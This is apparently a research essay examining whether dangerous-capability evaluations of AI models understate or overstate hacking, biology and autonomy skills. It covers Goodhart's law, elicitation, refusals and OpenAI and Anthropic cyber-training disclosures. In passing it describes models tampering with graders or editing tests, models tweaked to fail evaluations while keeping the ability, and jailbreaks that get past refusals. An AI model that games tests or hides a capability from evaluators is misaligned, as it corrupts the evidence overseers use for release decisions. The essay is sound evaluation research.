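# Whether dangerous AI capabilities are really untargeted by capability training

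## What does it mean for a capability to be untargeted?

Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether an AI model could help someone break into computer systems or make a biological weapon, or could carry out long projects without human supervision. AI developers run them before releasing a model, and some governments and independent groups run their own. The results influence decisions about release and safeguards, so it matters whether they tend to be too high or too low.

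According to the asymmetry argument, tests overstate abilities such as coding and mathematics, because developers put effort into improving them, and understate dangerous abilities, which don't get the same effort. This argument depends on an assumption about what developers train their models to do, which is less clear than it looks because a developer can improve an ability in several ways without intending to.

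### Training, benchmarks and Goodhart's law

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides the development of such a model into stages. Developers first collect data from across the internet and filter it, removing duplicates, some harmful content and sometimes passages that contain dangerous knowledge. They then pretrain the model on billions or trillions of examples. If the examples are text, the model learns to predict what comes next. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a base model with very broad knowledge.

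The developer refines the base model in post-training. Much of this is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training software reinforces whatever earned a reward. When a program can check success, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct or code passes its tests, this is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Bengio and colleagues say that recent gains in capability have come increasingly from post-training and from using more computing power when the model runs. Post-training also includes safety training, which teaches the model to refuse harmful requests. For testing, a developer may keep a helpful-only model, a version without this refusal training.

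A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. Benchmarks also shape the direction of AI development and play a growing part in regulation, according to Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, who reviewed about 110 studies of benchmarks' shortcomings for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre.

A model's score depends heavily on elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools, computing budget and fine-tuning that testers use to get its best performance. *Frontier Lag* (2026) estimates that nine successive downgrades to the test configuration would lower Claude Opus 4.6's score on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs to fix, from the public figure of 80.8% to 9.9%. Only three of the nine steps rest on direct measurements from that benchmark, so the 9.9% is rough, but even a much smaller drop would make a capable model look weak.

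Scores can also mislead in the other direction, for a reason economists noticed first. In 1975 Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to break down once central banks used them for control. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) traces the popular version of Goodhart's law to Marilyn Strathern, who wrote in 1997, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Embedded Agency* (2019) lists several mechanisms behind the law. In the regressional kind, the measure correlates imperfectly with the goal, so selecting hard on the measure also selects for the difference between the two. For example, a coach who drafts basketball players on height alone will pick some who are very tall but can't play. In the extremal kind, optimization leads to unusual situations where the old correlation no longer holds.

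*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) lists three ways the correlation weakens for AI benchmarks: training on public data that includes the test items, selective reporting, and tuning toward the preferences of the people who rate the answers. Test inflation is the part of a score that a developer gains through optimization and that does not carry over to comparable tasks outside the test. Some of the gain may carry over, since a model that practises thousands of programming problems usually does get better at programming.

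### The asymmetry argument

Set out as premises and a conclusion, the argument runs:

1. Tests overstate the abilities that developers optimize.
2. Tests understate the abilities that nobody optimizes.
3. Nobody optimizes dangerous abilities such as hacking, hazardous biology and autonomous operation.
4. Therefore tests understate dangerous abilities, and those abilities will surprise us upward.

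The premise under test is that dangerous capabilities are untargeted. It has an obvious commercial plausibility, since coding sells and bioweapons do not.

No standard statement of the whole argument seems to exist, but separate works make parts of it. Listwan (2024), in *Benchmarks of Progress vs Benchmarks of Peril*, contrasted the commercially valuable benchmarks that companies have a strong incentive to optimize for with the much smaller number of tests for dangerous abilities, and called this an "asymmetry". His point was that the dangerous-ability tests are neglected, and he did not infer that their results err in a particular direction. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, argued that companies underestimate what their models can do because they elicit them poorly in dangerous-capability tests, for example by leaving out crucial tools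 or letting a run fail over a badly formatted answer.

Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) come closest to stating both halves of the asymmetry argument in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*. They argue that benchmarks overstate capability because a task precise enough to grade automatically is also precise enough to train on. They also argue that benchmarks understate capability when a model fails for incidental reasons, such as a rate limit or a CAPTCHA, or when good elicitation costs too much to repeat across hundreds of tasks. On their account, both errors can affect the same benchmark. The asymmetry argument goes further by assigning overstatement to useful abilities and understatement to dangerous ones.

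Benchmarks that AI companies optimize for may overstate models' capabilities less than Goodhart's law might suggest. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimated capabilities twice, once from benchmarks that companies optimize for and once from benchmarks that they do not. The optimized set gave estimates only 0.12 units higher on the study's scale, or about two months of progress, and random splits of the benchmarks produced differences nearly as large. This is evidence against severe inflation across all optimized benchmarks, although an average over many benchmarks could hide serious inflation in a few of them.

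"Understate" is also ambiguous, and the argument relies on that ambiguity. A test might understate available capability, which is what the model can do now when it cooperates and testers elicit its abilities well. Or it might understate reachable capability, which is what the same model could do after a modest amount of further training on the task. Suppose a model solves 30% of a set of hacking tasks with the best available prompting, and 60% after a week of fine-tuning. The 30% score accurately measures available capability but understates what a determined attacker with access to the weights could get the model to do.

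A surprising result also doesn't require a measurement error. If the next model solves 60% with no fine-tuning, people may well be surprised, but both scores could be right if the capability rose between the two tests.

### Why developers test for hacking, biology and autonomy

The three domains come from companies' own safety policies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counts twelve companies with published policies. It gives biological weapons, cyberattacks, autonomous replication and automated AI research as examples of abilities for which such policies set thresholds.

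Developers test for hacking because, according to METR, a capable model could find valuable vulnerabilities or help attackers disable critical infrastructure at scale. They test for hazardous biology because, according to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the abilities that help to discover cures can also lower the barriers to making and using weapons. They test for autonomy, including AI research, because a model that can improve AI systems or keep itself running unaided could become hard to control. The law now gives them another reason to test, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* presents the company's assessments of cyber, biological and loss-of-control risk as a way to meet Californian and European rules.

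### Four ways to target a capability

The most direct way to target a capability is to train on the task itself. A developer that wanted a model to be better at hacking could build thousands of hacking exercises, have a program check each attempt, and reward success. That would raise real ability, and it might also inflate scores on any test that resembled the exercises. Pretraining makes it harder to say whether a capability was targeted. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a task can be absent from the explicit training objective and still closely resemble material in the pretraining data. Write-ups of old security competitions are common online, so a model with no hacking exercises in its reinforcement learning may still have been pretrained on many worked solutions.

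A developer can also train on a task's ingredients, the smaller skills needed to do it. Spillover is real improvement in one ability caused by training aimed at another. It can happen without the developer intending it, and the developer may discover it only from test results.

Choosing models by test score is a subtler kind of pressure. Bengio and colleagues describe developers as alternating between post-training and testing until the results meet their specifications. A test used this way shapes the model even if none of its items enter the training data, and because scores are noisy, the version chosen will tend to owe part of its score to luck. For dangerous abilities, developers could even select for lower scores, since a policy that attaches expensive safeguards to high scores gives them some reason to prefer low ones. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from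 Google DeepMind, gives one purpose of active elicitation as verifying that nobody has tweaked a model to fail its tests while keeping the ability.

Finally, a developer can build tools and prompts for a task without changing the model. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) cites Project Naptime, which added new scaffolding (software that lets a model use tools and work in steps) to an existing model and tested how well it could exploit software vulnerabilities. The model exploited 71% of them with one attempt at each, and all of them with several attempts. This kind of gain closes part of an elicitation shortfall, the amount by which a score falls below what the model can already do. It doesn't inflate the score, provided that a real attacker could build similar scaffolding.

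In the narrow sense, a capability is targeted if a developer trains for it directly or uses scores on it to choose between models. Most claims that dangerous capabilities are untargeted mean only that developers don't train for them directly. The asymmetry argument for understatement depends on the stronger claim that nobody has worked to develop or draw out the capability. A developer may have done much of that work while improving coding or building products, even if the training set contains no dangerous tasks.

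### An example: finding a memory bug

A C program might copy a user's name into a 64-character space in memory without checking the name's length. If somebody enters 200 characters, the extra characters overwrite whatever is next to that space. Usually the program crashes, but an attacker who chooses the extra characters carefully may be able to take control of it.

To find the bug, a model has to read unfamiliar code, follow a value from where it enters the program to where the copying happens, notice the missing check, write an input that should trigger the fault, run the program and interpret the crash. Each of those steps is ordinary debugging. A developer that rewards a model for repairing broken software is training all of them, even if no task mentions security. Such training heavily targets the skills needed to find memory bugs without targeting that task itself.

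*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes finding a vulnerability from turning it into a working exploit and from combining such pieces into a complete attack chain. An ordinary programmer who finds the overflow can fix it by adding a length check, without writing an exploit. Routine coding tasks therefore probably train exploit-writing less thoroughly than bug-finding, though general skill at long, fiddly programming work presumably helps with both.

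The hacking skill of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, may be spillover from other training. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* (2026), the company did not train the model on security tasks, and the skill arose from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous behaviour. *Thoughts On Claude Mythos* (2026), a blog post, disputes this and attributes the jump in skill to explicit reinforcement learning, but only as a suspicion. Outsiders cannot tell which account is right because developers publish little about their training data. On either account, the model was trained intensively in the skills that hacking requires.

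### Two rival objections

If dangerous skills come from coding and science training, tests may overstate them for the same reason that they overstate useful skills. This objection reverses the asymmetry argument, and the format of the tests lends it some support. In a capture-the-flag challenge, a common hacking test, the model must recover a hidden string, and a program checks the answer. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses tasks of exactly that form, and Kapoor and colleagues note that training runs increasingly resemble benchmarks, to the point where leading test platforms double as training platforms. Coding and hacking results can also rise together. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced significant advances in both for its model Astra in August 2026.

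But coding and hacking scores that rise together may simply reflect real skill in both. The objection works only if a hacking test also rewards whatever inflates the coding score. A knack for exploiting automatic graders might qualify. Memorised answers to particular coding problems would not, because they raise only the coding score. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) warns that gains on an optimized coding benchmark may not extend even to other coding work, and gains that narrow would add very little to a model's hacking skill or its hacking score. Inflation therefore carries over from coding scores to hacking scores only under certain conditions, which can be stated formally.

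The rival objection is that "untargeted" is the wrong word, because developers work to suppress dangerous abilities. They train models to refuse, filter hazardous material out of the data, and may avoid training in areas that worry them. Tests may then understate dangerous abilities after all, but the asymmetry argument would have reached that conclusion from a false premise.

Refusals can hide a capability from a test. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) tested four models on questions about hazardous chemistry in two formats. The models refused almost none of the multiple-choice questions. In an open-ended version, o1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro complied with only 10 to 15% of dangerous requests, and GPT-4o complied with half. A tester who counted each of these refusals as a wrong answer would have recorded very little knowledge in o1,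 even though it got 70 to 75% of the multiple-choice questions right.

However, suppressing a capability does not always cause a measurement error. If a developer filters virology out of the pretraining data and the model knows less virology as a result, a low score accurately measures the model's available capability, though how easily someone could restore the knowledge remains an open question. Refusal training, by contrast, can leave the ability in place but keep it from showing up in the test results.

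Both objections can apply to the same score. Habits picked up from coding benchmarks might inflate a model's score on a hacking test, while refusals on a third of the tasks lower it. Testing a helpful-only model removes most of the refusals but not the habits.

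## When would a dangerous-capability score inherit the inflation of a coding or science benchmark?

Extra coding training can raise a model's hacking score either by making the model better at hacking or by teaching it something that earns points on tests and is no use anywhere else. Only the points gained through test tricks are a measurement error. If the model can break into more systems than its predecessor could, a higher score is correct, regardless of where the skill came from.

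A model's score on a hacking test may reflect the real gains from coding training without any of the inflation in its coding scores. Listing what goes into a score helps show when it reflects both.

### The score equation

*score = available capability + test inflation − elicitation shortfall*

*available capability = (loading × general ability) + domain-specific skill*

Every term in the first line is in points on the test, so available capability is the score the model would get without inflation or shortfall. General ability is whatever makes a model better at many tasks at once, and the loading is how many points one unit of general ability adds to available capability on this test. Domain-specific skill covers the rest, such as knowing how to get past a particular kind of memory protection.

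Spillover from coding training increases what a model can do, and its dangerous-capability score rises as a result. This is true whether the training raises general ability or teaches particular skills that hacking also needs. Filtering hazardous material out of the training data lowers the score by reducing domain-specific skill, and refusals lower it further.

The equation is only a bookkeeping device. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI capability has no interval scale, meaning a scale on which every unit represents the same amount of improvement, as every degree Celsius represents the same increase in temperature. Going from 90 to 95 on a hacking test may take much more skill than going from 40 to 45. A loading estimated from weak models therefore needn't hold for strong ones, and 15 points on one test isn't the same quantity as 15 points on another. But the asymmetry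 argument is about whether scores are too high or too low, which doesn't depend on how much skill each point represents.

### An invented example

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a coding benchmark has 15 points of inflation and 40% of it carries over to a test of exploit-writing, so the exploit test inherits 6 points. The model's general ability of 50, with a loading of 0.6, contributes 30 points to its available capability on the exploit test, and domain-specific skill adds 10, for a total of 40. Two teams test this model. One loses 10 points to poor elicitation because its setup is clumsy, and the other loses only 2.

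| | Poor elicitation | Good elicitation |
|---|---|---|
| Available capability | 40 | 40 |
| Inherited inflation | +6 | +6 |
| Elicitation shortfall | −10 | −2 |
| Score | 36 | 44 |
| Error | 4 too low | 4 too high |

If nobody optimizes for the exploit test, its score is too high exactly when the inherited inflation exceeds the elicitation shortfall. If the coding benchmark is inflated by 15 points, more than two thirds of that inflation would have to carry over to exceed a 10-point shortfall, but only more than about 13% to exceed a 2-point shortfall. A developer that trained directly on exploit challenges would add inflation specific to the exploit test, which would also offset the shortfall.

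This condition does not depend on the loading. Suppose more coding training raised the model's general ability from 50 to 60. Available capability would rise to 46, and the two teams would record 42 and 50, still 4 too low and 4 too high. So evidence that dangerous skills improve along with coding skills counts against the claim that nobody is developing them, but it does not show whether the measured scores are too high or too low.

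The example also shows how a score can rise unexpectedly when the model hasn't changed. If the clumsy team repaired its setup and tested the same model again, the score would rise from 36 to 44. Anyone who assumed that the setup had stayed the same would mistake this for an 8-point gain in capability.

### Tests can be easier than the world

Even a score with no inflation or shortfall could overstate what a model would achieve in practice. In an exploit test, the model might be given a small program that is guaranteed to contain a flaw. A real attacker may face millions of lines of code, no usable flaw in the part they can reach, and defenders who notice failed attempts. A model that solves 44% of the test might therefore succeed against a much smaller share of real targets.

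This gap is a problem of construct validity, psychologists' term for whether a measurement reflects what it is supposed to measure. It would exist even if no developer had ever looked at the test, so it isn't test inflation, which concerns comparable tasks outside the test. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) argues, for example, that people care whether a system can do mathematics, not how it does on a particular mathematical benchmark.

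A gap between a model's test score and its real-world performance is easy to mistake for evidence of inflation. If a model does well on a hacking test but badly against real networks, its developers may have over-optimized for the test, or the test may just have been easy. A test can also understate real-world performance. One that stops the model at its first serious mistake may be harder than a real attack in which a skilled person can correct the mistake.

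### How inflation travels between tests

A dangerous-capability score can inherit a benchmark's inflation when the two tests share a format. Programs grade many coding benchmarks and many hacking challenges, so a model that has learned to guess what the grading program checks for, or to tamper with it, can do so on both. Similarly, a model that can often pick the right option from the wording of the choices alone could score higher on both a multiple-choice science exam and a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology, without being any better at helping someone in a laboratory.

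Some skill with the format reflects real capability, however. Fluency with the command line helps on hacking tests, but it would help a real attacker just as much, so it counts as available capability. An advantage is inflation if it would disappear on comparable work graded differently.

Inflation from leaked test material carries over in fewer cases. Kearns describes how models can reach unrealistic scores by memorising test items from their training data, and cites studies in which paraphrasing a question, or changing the names in an arithmetic problem, changed performance drastically. Memorised answers to a coding benchmark inflate a hacking score only if the two tests share material, but leaks could still inflate both scores separately. A single scrape of the internet could collect both solutions to coding problems and write-ups of old hacking competitions. The two errors would then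 have a common cause, but neither would cause the other, so replacing the leaked coding problems would not fix the hacking test.

Selection pressure is harder to see, because it can inflate a score without the model learning anything from the test.

### Picking the best of several noisy scores

Suppose a developer has three versions of a model that are equally good at coding. Each version's benchmark score is off by a random amount, with a standard deviation of 4 points, and is as likely to be too high as too low. If the developer releases the version with the highest score, that score will on average be about 3.4 points too high. With a hundred equally good versions, it would be about 10 points too high.

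This is regressional Goodhart, which decision analysts call the optimizer's curse. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) attributes the disappointment that follows to selection, not to bias in the original estimates, and proposes a Bayesian correction that moves each estimate toward the average. If the versions' true abilities have a standard deviation of 3 points and the noise has a standard deviation of 4, the variances are 9 and 16, so only 9/25 of any lead is likely to be real. A version that scores 10 points above average is probably about 3.6 points better than average. *Embedded Agency* cautions that such an estimate deserves trust only if its assumptions describe the world reasonably well.

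The hacking score inherits inflation from the coding benchmark if the errors on the two tests are correlated. If the chosen version was just lucky on the coding benchmark, that luck should not carry over to a hacking test, and the expected inherited inflation is zero. But the version might format its answers in a way that both tests' graders happen to accept, which would raise both scores. If the errors on the two tests are normally distributed, have the same spread and correlate at 0.4, about 40% of the 3.4 points, or 1.4 points, carries over. If a developer chose versions by their hacking scores, that would inflate the hacking score directly, and none of that inflation would be inherited from the coding benchmark.

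When the versions differ in ability, a developer who selects on a coding score also finds versions that are better at coding. Some of those will be better at hacking as well. These gains in the released model are real, even though they come from the same choice that inflated the coding score.

### What the theorems say about large errors

In the example above, selection inflates the score but does no other harm. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) addresses a worse problem, in which optimizing a measure further becomes ineffective or harmful. Several later papers work out when this happens, which depends on how often very large errors occur.

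*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) writes the measure as the goal plus an error, much as the score equation does, and examines the candidates with the highest measured values. If the goal and the error are independent and both follow a normal distribution, where extreme values are very rare, the measure becomes less and less informative among these top candidates, but extremely slowly. If the error follows a power law, so that huge errors are uncommon but not negligible, and the goal has a thinner tail or an upper limit, the measure and the goal can become negatively correlated among the top candidates. The paper calls Goodhart's law "weak" when over-optimizing the measure is merely useless for the goal and "strong" when it is harmful.

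The negative correlation arises because a weak candidate needs a larger error than a strong one to clear a high bar, and with power-law errors, candidates that need larger errors tend to overshoot the bar by more. Among those that clear it, the highest scores therefore tend to belong to the weaker candidates. In one case that El-Mhamdi and Hoang plot, the goal improves as selection gets stricter, then falls sharply back toward its level with no selection.

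Even when a measure correlates at 0.99 with the goal, selecting fewer than the top 14% of candidates could be counterproductive if its errors are thick-tailed, according to El-Mhamdi and Hoang's rule of thumb. For normally distributed errors, their formula puts the limit at roughly one candidate in 50 billion.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves related results for selection above a threshold, assuming the error is independent of the true value. If the error's tail is heavy enough compared with the true value's, the average true value of the selected candidates returns to its pre-selection level as the threshold rises indefinitely. If the error's tail is light enough and the true value has no upper bound, that average keeps rising without limit. The paper also examines two reward models, which are programs that grade a language model's answers during training,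 and finds their grades mostly consistent with light tails. This is mildly reassuring, but the reward models were small and medium-sized, and a reward model's grades may go wrong differently from the pass-or-fail checks that coding benchmarks use.

The assumption of independence is a weak spot, and Kwa and colleagues say that reality seems to violate it. Stronger coding models may also be better at exploiting graders, in which case ability and inflation rise together. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption. For normally distributed quantities where the goal varies more than the error, they show that the expected goal still rises in proportion to the selection threshold, by the fraction

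*(a + c) / (a + b + 2c)*

where *a* is the variance of the goal, *b* is the variance of the error and *c* is the covariance between them. With *a* = 4, *b* = 1 and no covariance, 80% of an extreme score reflects the goal. If *c* is +1, so that better models also tend to have more inflation, the figure falls to about 71%. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this "benign", since the measure loses its correlation with the goal at the top while the goal goes on improving. They also construct a heavy-tailed case in which large errors go with low values of the goal, and there selection drives the goal down to its minimum.

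These results are about limits, and a benchmark score can't exceed 100%. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that a bounded quantity can't be strictly heavy-tailed, and treat it as heavy-tailed in effect if a heavy-tailed distribution describes its large values well. On a coding benchmark, light-tailed error probably means many small lucky gains, while heavy-tailed error means one trick that works on a large share of the tasks, such as editing the tests that check the answer. A trick like that could make the coding score nearly meaningless and also raise the score on a hacking test whose grader has the same weakness. But leaking all the answers to a coding benchmark would also produce an enormous error, and none of it would carry over to the hacking test. We therefore can't tell how much of a coding benchmark's inflation carries over just from knowing how large it is.

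The inflation of a coding or science benchmark usually sets a ceiling on what a dangerous-capability score can inherit from it, because an advantage is usually worth no more on the second test than on the first. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* put the average advantage of optimized benchmarks at about two months of progress. If coding and science benchmarks are typical of that average, a hacking or biology test that inherited only part of their inflation would be inflated by less than two months, and even a moderate elicitation shortfall would lower the score by more than the inflation raised it.

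### Do hazardous scores track general ability?

Research on the loading borrows from the study of human intelligence. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call this pattern of correlations "general intelligence". *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) applies the idea directly to AI, treating a set of benchmarks as the mental tests and model releases as the people who take them.

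In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) applied this approach to hazardous knowledge. They collected scores for 26 chat models on 12 ordinary benchmarks of reasoning, mathematics and general knowledge, and used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of scores that varied most between models. This sum captured about 71% of the variation, and they used it to measure each model's general capability. They then compared it with the models' results on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a set of questions about knowledge relevant to biological, chemical and cyber attacks.

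The rank correlations between hazardous knowledge and general capability were 87.5% for biology, 81.1% for chemistry and 86.0% for cybersecurity. (Ren and colleagues print them as negative numbers because they scored the hazard questions so that higher meant safer.) GPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level science questions, had a correlation of 77.7%, so hazardous knowledge correlated with general capability at least as closely as legitimate scientific knowledge did. Its correlations with the computing power used in training were similar, at 91.1%, 83.0% and 85.7%.

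This is strong evidence that, in 2024, models could acquire more hazardous knowledge without anyone targeting it. It is weaker evidence about hazardous skill today, because the test consisted of questions and no model had to carry out an attack or plan an experiment. The models also ranged from one with half a billion parameters to Mixtral 8x22B, which is hundreds of times larger. Across such a wide range, almost any two knowledge tests will produce similar rankings.

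Ren and colleagues found a quite different pattern for jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. Resistance to three kinds of jailbreak correlated with general capability at only −28% to −43%. Refusals contribute to the elicitation shortfall, so the shortfall may vary a lot between equally capable models. Testers therefore have to measure it for each model rather than infer it from the general capability score.

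Later analyses cover more recent models and harder benchmarks, though most of these benchmarks don't measure dangerous capabilities. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The median is 0.79 for pairs within a category, such as mathematics or coding, and still 0.68 for pairs from different categories. Because of this agreement, Epoch AI combines 41 benchmarks into a single scale, the Capabilities Index.

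In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the largest component accounts for about half the variation in scores, and all the benchmarks that contribute most to it have positive weights of similar size. The post describes two possible worlds that could produce this pattern. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so a developer that raises it improves the model at everything. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and rise together only because customers want all of them and developers work on each.

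If the deep account is right, a model gets better at dangerous skills such as hacking and hazardous biology whenever it gets better at anything, and no developer can prevent this by declining to train on those subjects. If the contingent account is right, a skill that nobody pays for should fall behind, unless it draws on some of the same abilities as a skill that people do pay for.

Epoch AI offers one piece of evidence for the contingent world, and calls it weak. A second, much smaller component in the data separates Anthropic's Claude models from the rest. They do well on tasks that involve acting on a computer and less well on vision and advanced mathematics, which matches what Anthropic appears to have concentrated on. Epoch AI suggests that a better test would be to find an uncontaminated benchmark of something unusual and see whether scores on it follow the general dimension. A dangerous-capability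 test might serve this purpose, but only if its subject is unusual for the models, and Epoch AI points out that outsiders don't know what the models saw in training.

Kearns's thesis suggests that the general dimension partly reflects model size. He analysed 4,395 models on 19 reasoning tasks, a far larger sample than in the other studies. The average rank correlation between tasks was 0.64. When he subtracted the performance predicted from each model's parameter count, the average fell to 0.48, and a few pairs of tasks became slightly negatively correlated. A standard factor analysis of the same data produced one dominant factor with 72% of the shared variation, which Kearns interprets as largely a stand-in for size. When he included size in a revised model, three factors replaced the dominant one, accounting for 41%, 36% and 14%. The smallest covered tasks that require keeping track of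 several steps, and it appeared mainly in the largest models.

Kearns may take this interpretation a little too far. Size explained only about 47% of the variation in the dominant factor, so something other than parameter count was making some models better overall, and an average correlation of 0.48 after the adjustment is still substantial. His revised model also predicted performance on unseen tasks only slightly better than a standard component analysis did, and the difference was not statistically significant. His results do show that correlations across models of very different sizes overstate how strongly two abilities correlate among models of the same size.

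Larger models are better at coding and also know more virology, but this doesn't show that teaching a given model to code would teach it virology. For the asymmetry argument, that correlation is enough to predict that hazardous knowledge will rise with each larger generation. But the claim that coding or science training spills over into dangerous skill needs support from comparisons that hold size fixed.

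### Correlated scores and shared inflation

None of these correlations measures inflation. If every model's hacking score were 6 points too high, the models would rank in the same order, so the rank correlation with general capability would not change. A correlation of 87.5% would be the same whether the scores were accurate or all 20 points too high.

Differences in inflation between models do affect a correlation, but their effect is hard to distinguish from real spillover. In another invented example, true coding ability has a variance of 100 across a group of models, and coding inflation, which is unrelated to ability, has a variance of 25. If each point of coding ability brings 0.6 points of hacking ability and no inflation carries over, the covariance between the models' coding and hacking scores is 0.6 × 100 = 60. If each point of coding ability brings only 0.5 points of hacking ability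 but 40% of the inflation carries over, the covariance is 0.5 × 100 + 0.4 × 25, which is also 60. Someone who had only the two sets of scores could not tell which case produced them.

A low correlation would be just as ambiguous. Inflation that affects only the coding benchmark, refusals that vary between models, and a hacking test with few tasks all act like noise and weaken the relationship between the two scores. A researcher might therefore conclude that hacking is a separate skill even when the models' hacking ability has followed their coding ability.

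Correlations can also mislead us about what training will do. *Embedded Agency* calls this problem causal Goodhart, and gives the example of someone who notices that umbrellas go with rain and carries one to make it rain. Among existing models, good coding scores go with good hacking scores. But if a developer raises a model's coding score by training on the benchmark's leaked answers, there is no reason to expect its hacking score to rise too.

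To measure how much inflation carries over, researchers would need to compare the errors in the scores. They could write new coding and hacking tasks as difficult as the old ones and record how far each model's results drop on each. If the models with the largest drop in coding also had the largest drop in hacking, that would suggest shared inflation, or at least a common cause. New tasks in the old format would expose memorised answers, but tricks that fool the grader would still work. To expose those, researchers would also have to change the grading, for instance by having experts read the model's work or by trying its exploits on real software.

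## Do developers train their models to hack?

In February 2026 OpenAI said it had trained a model directly to find security flaws in software. Two months later Anthropic announced a model that was far better at hacking than its predecessors, and said it had not explicitly trained the model to hack. OpenAI's statement contradicts the premise that capability training doesn't target hacking, while Anthropic's seems to support it. But each statement is only a sentence or two long, and neither company described its training tasks.

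### What the two companies disclosed

OpenAI used to describe hacking skill as a by-product. *Introducing GPT‑5.2‑Codex* (2025) says that general improvements in the company's models also brought sudden gains in specialised fields such as cybersecurity. It cites three jumps on a set of professional-level capture-the-flag challenges, one each with GPT-5-Codex, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.2-Codex. All three models were built for coding.

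OpenAI said in *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) that the model was the first it had "directly trained to identify software vulnerabilities". This statement covers finding flaws but not exploiting them. GPT‑5.3‑Codex was also the first model that OpenAI treated as "High" in cyber capability, a level at which a model could remove the bottlenecks that limit large-scale attacks. OpenAI did this as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model had reached that level.

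OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes another kind of cyber training, in which the company taught the model to help with security questions that could serve either attackers or defenders, but to refuse requests for things like malware. Such training can raise a model's score on hacking tests by removing refusals, even if the model learns nothing new about hacking.

OpenAI has been less specific about later models. The training section of OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) covers data sources and reinforcement learning in general terms and doesn't mention hacking. In May 2026 the company previewed GPT-5.5-Cyber, a variant for vetted security professionals. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) says the company trained the variant mainly to refuse less and didn't intend it to be much more skilled. The full version followed in June.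 OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) describes this version as more capable as well as more permissive, but doesn't explain where the extra capability came from.

GPT-6 Astra is the first model OpenAI has placed at the "Critical" cyber level, which is above "High". OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) covers how the company trained Astra to refuse harmful cyber requests and stay within its authorised scope, but not whether it trained Astra to hack. When OpenAI first announced Astra's gains in coding and cybersecurity in August, it didn't mention cyber training either.

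Anthropic's *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) states, "We did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities."

| Date | Model | Statement about cyber training | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 December 2025 | GPT-5.2-Codex | General improvements also bring jumps in cybersecurity | OpenAI |
| 5 February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | First model directly trained to identify vulnerabilities | OpenAI |
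| 7 April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Not explicitly trained for its hacking skills | Carlini and colleagues |
| 23 April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | None in the system card's training section | OpenAI |
| 7 May 2026 | GPT-5.5-Cyber (preview) | Trained mainly to be more permissive | OpenAI |
| 22 June 2026 | GPT-5.5-Cyber (full version) | More permissive and more capable, with no method given | OpenAI |
| 1 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Trained to refuse harmful cyber requests; nothing on training for skill | OpenAI |

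A gap in this table doesn't mean that the developer denied training the model to hack. A developer that finds a useful kind of training has little reason to leave it out of the next model, and OpenAI hinted that others would follow when it called GPT-5.3-Codex the "first". It seems more likely than not that GPT-5.5 and Astra also had some direct training in finding vulnerabilities, but OpenAI hasn't confirmed it.

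### Anthropic's by-product claim

Carlini and colleagues argue that general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy made Mythos Preview better at both patching and exploiting vulnerabilities.

In one experiment, Anthropic's earlier model Claude Opus 4.6 tried to turn flaws it had found in the Firefox browser into working exploits, and succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181 working exploits, and 29 more attempts got as far as controlling a processor register.

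They also ran the models on about 7,000 entry points in roughly a thousand open-source projects and graded the worst crash each model could cause, from tier 1 for a basic crash to tier 5 for complete control over what the program does next. Opus 4.6's best result was a single tier 3 crash. Mythos Preview reached tier 5 on ten fully patched targets.

Only a month earlier, Anthropic had written that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them, and its success rate at developing exploits unaided was close to zero. If the same general improvements drive both skills, as the by-product claim holds, it is not obvious why exploitation lagged so far behind and then caught up within one model generation.

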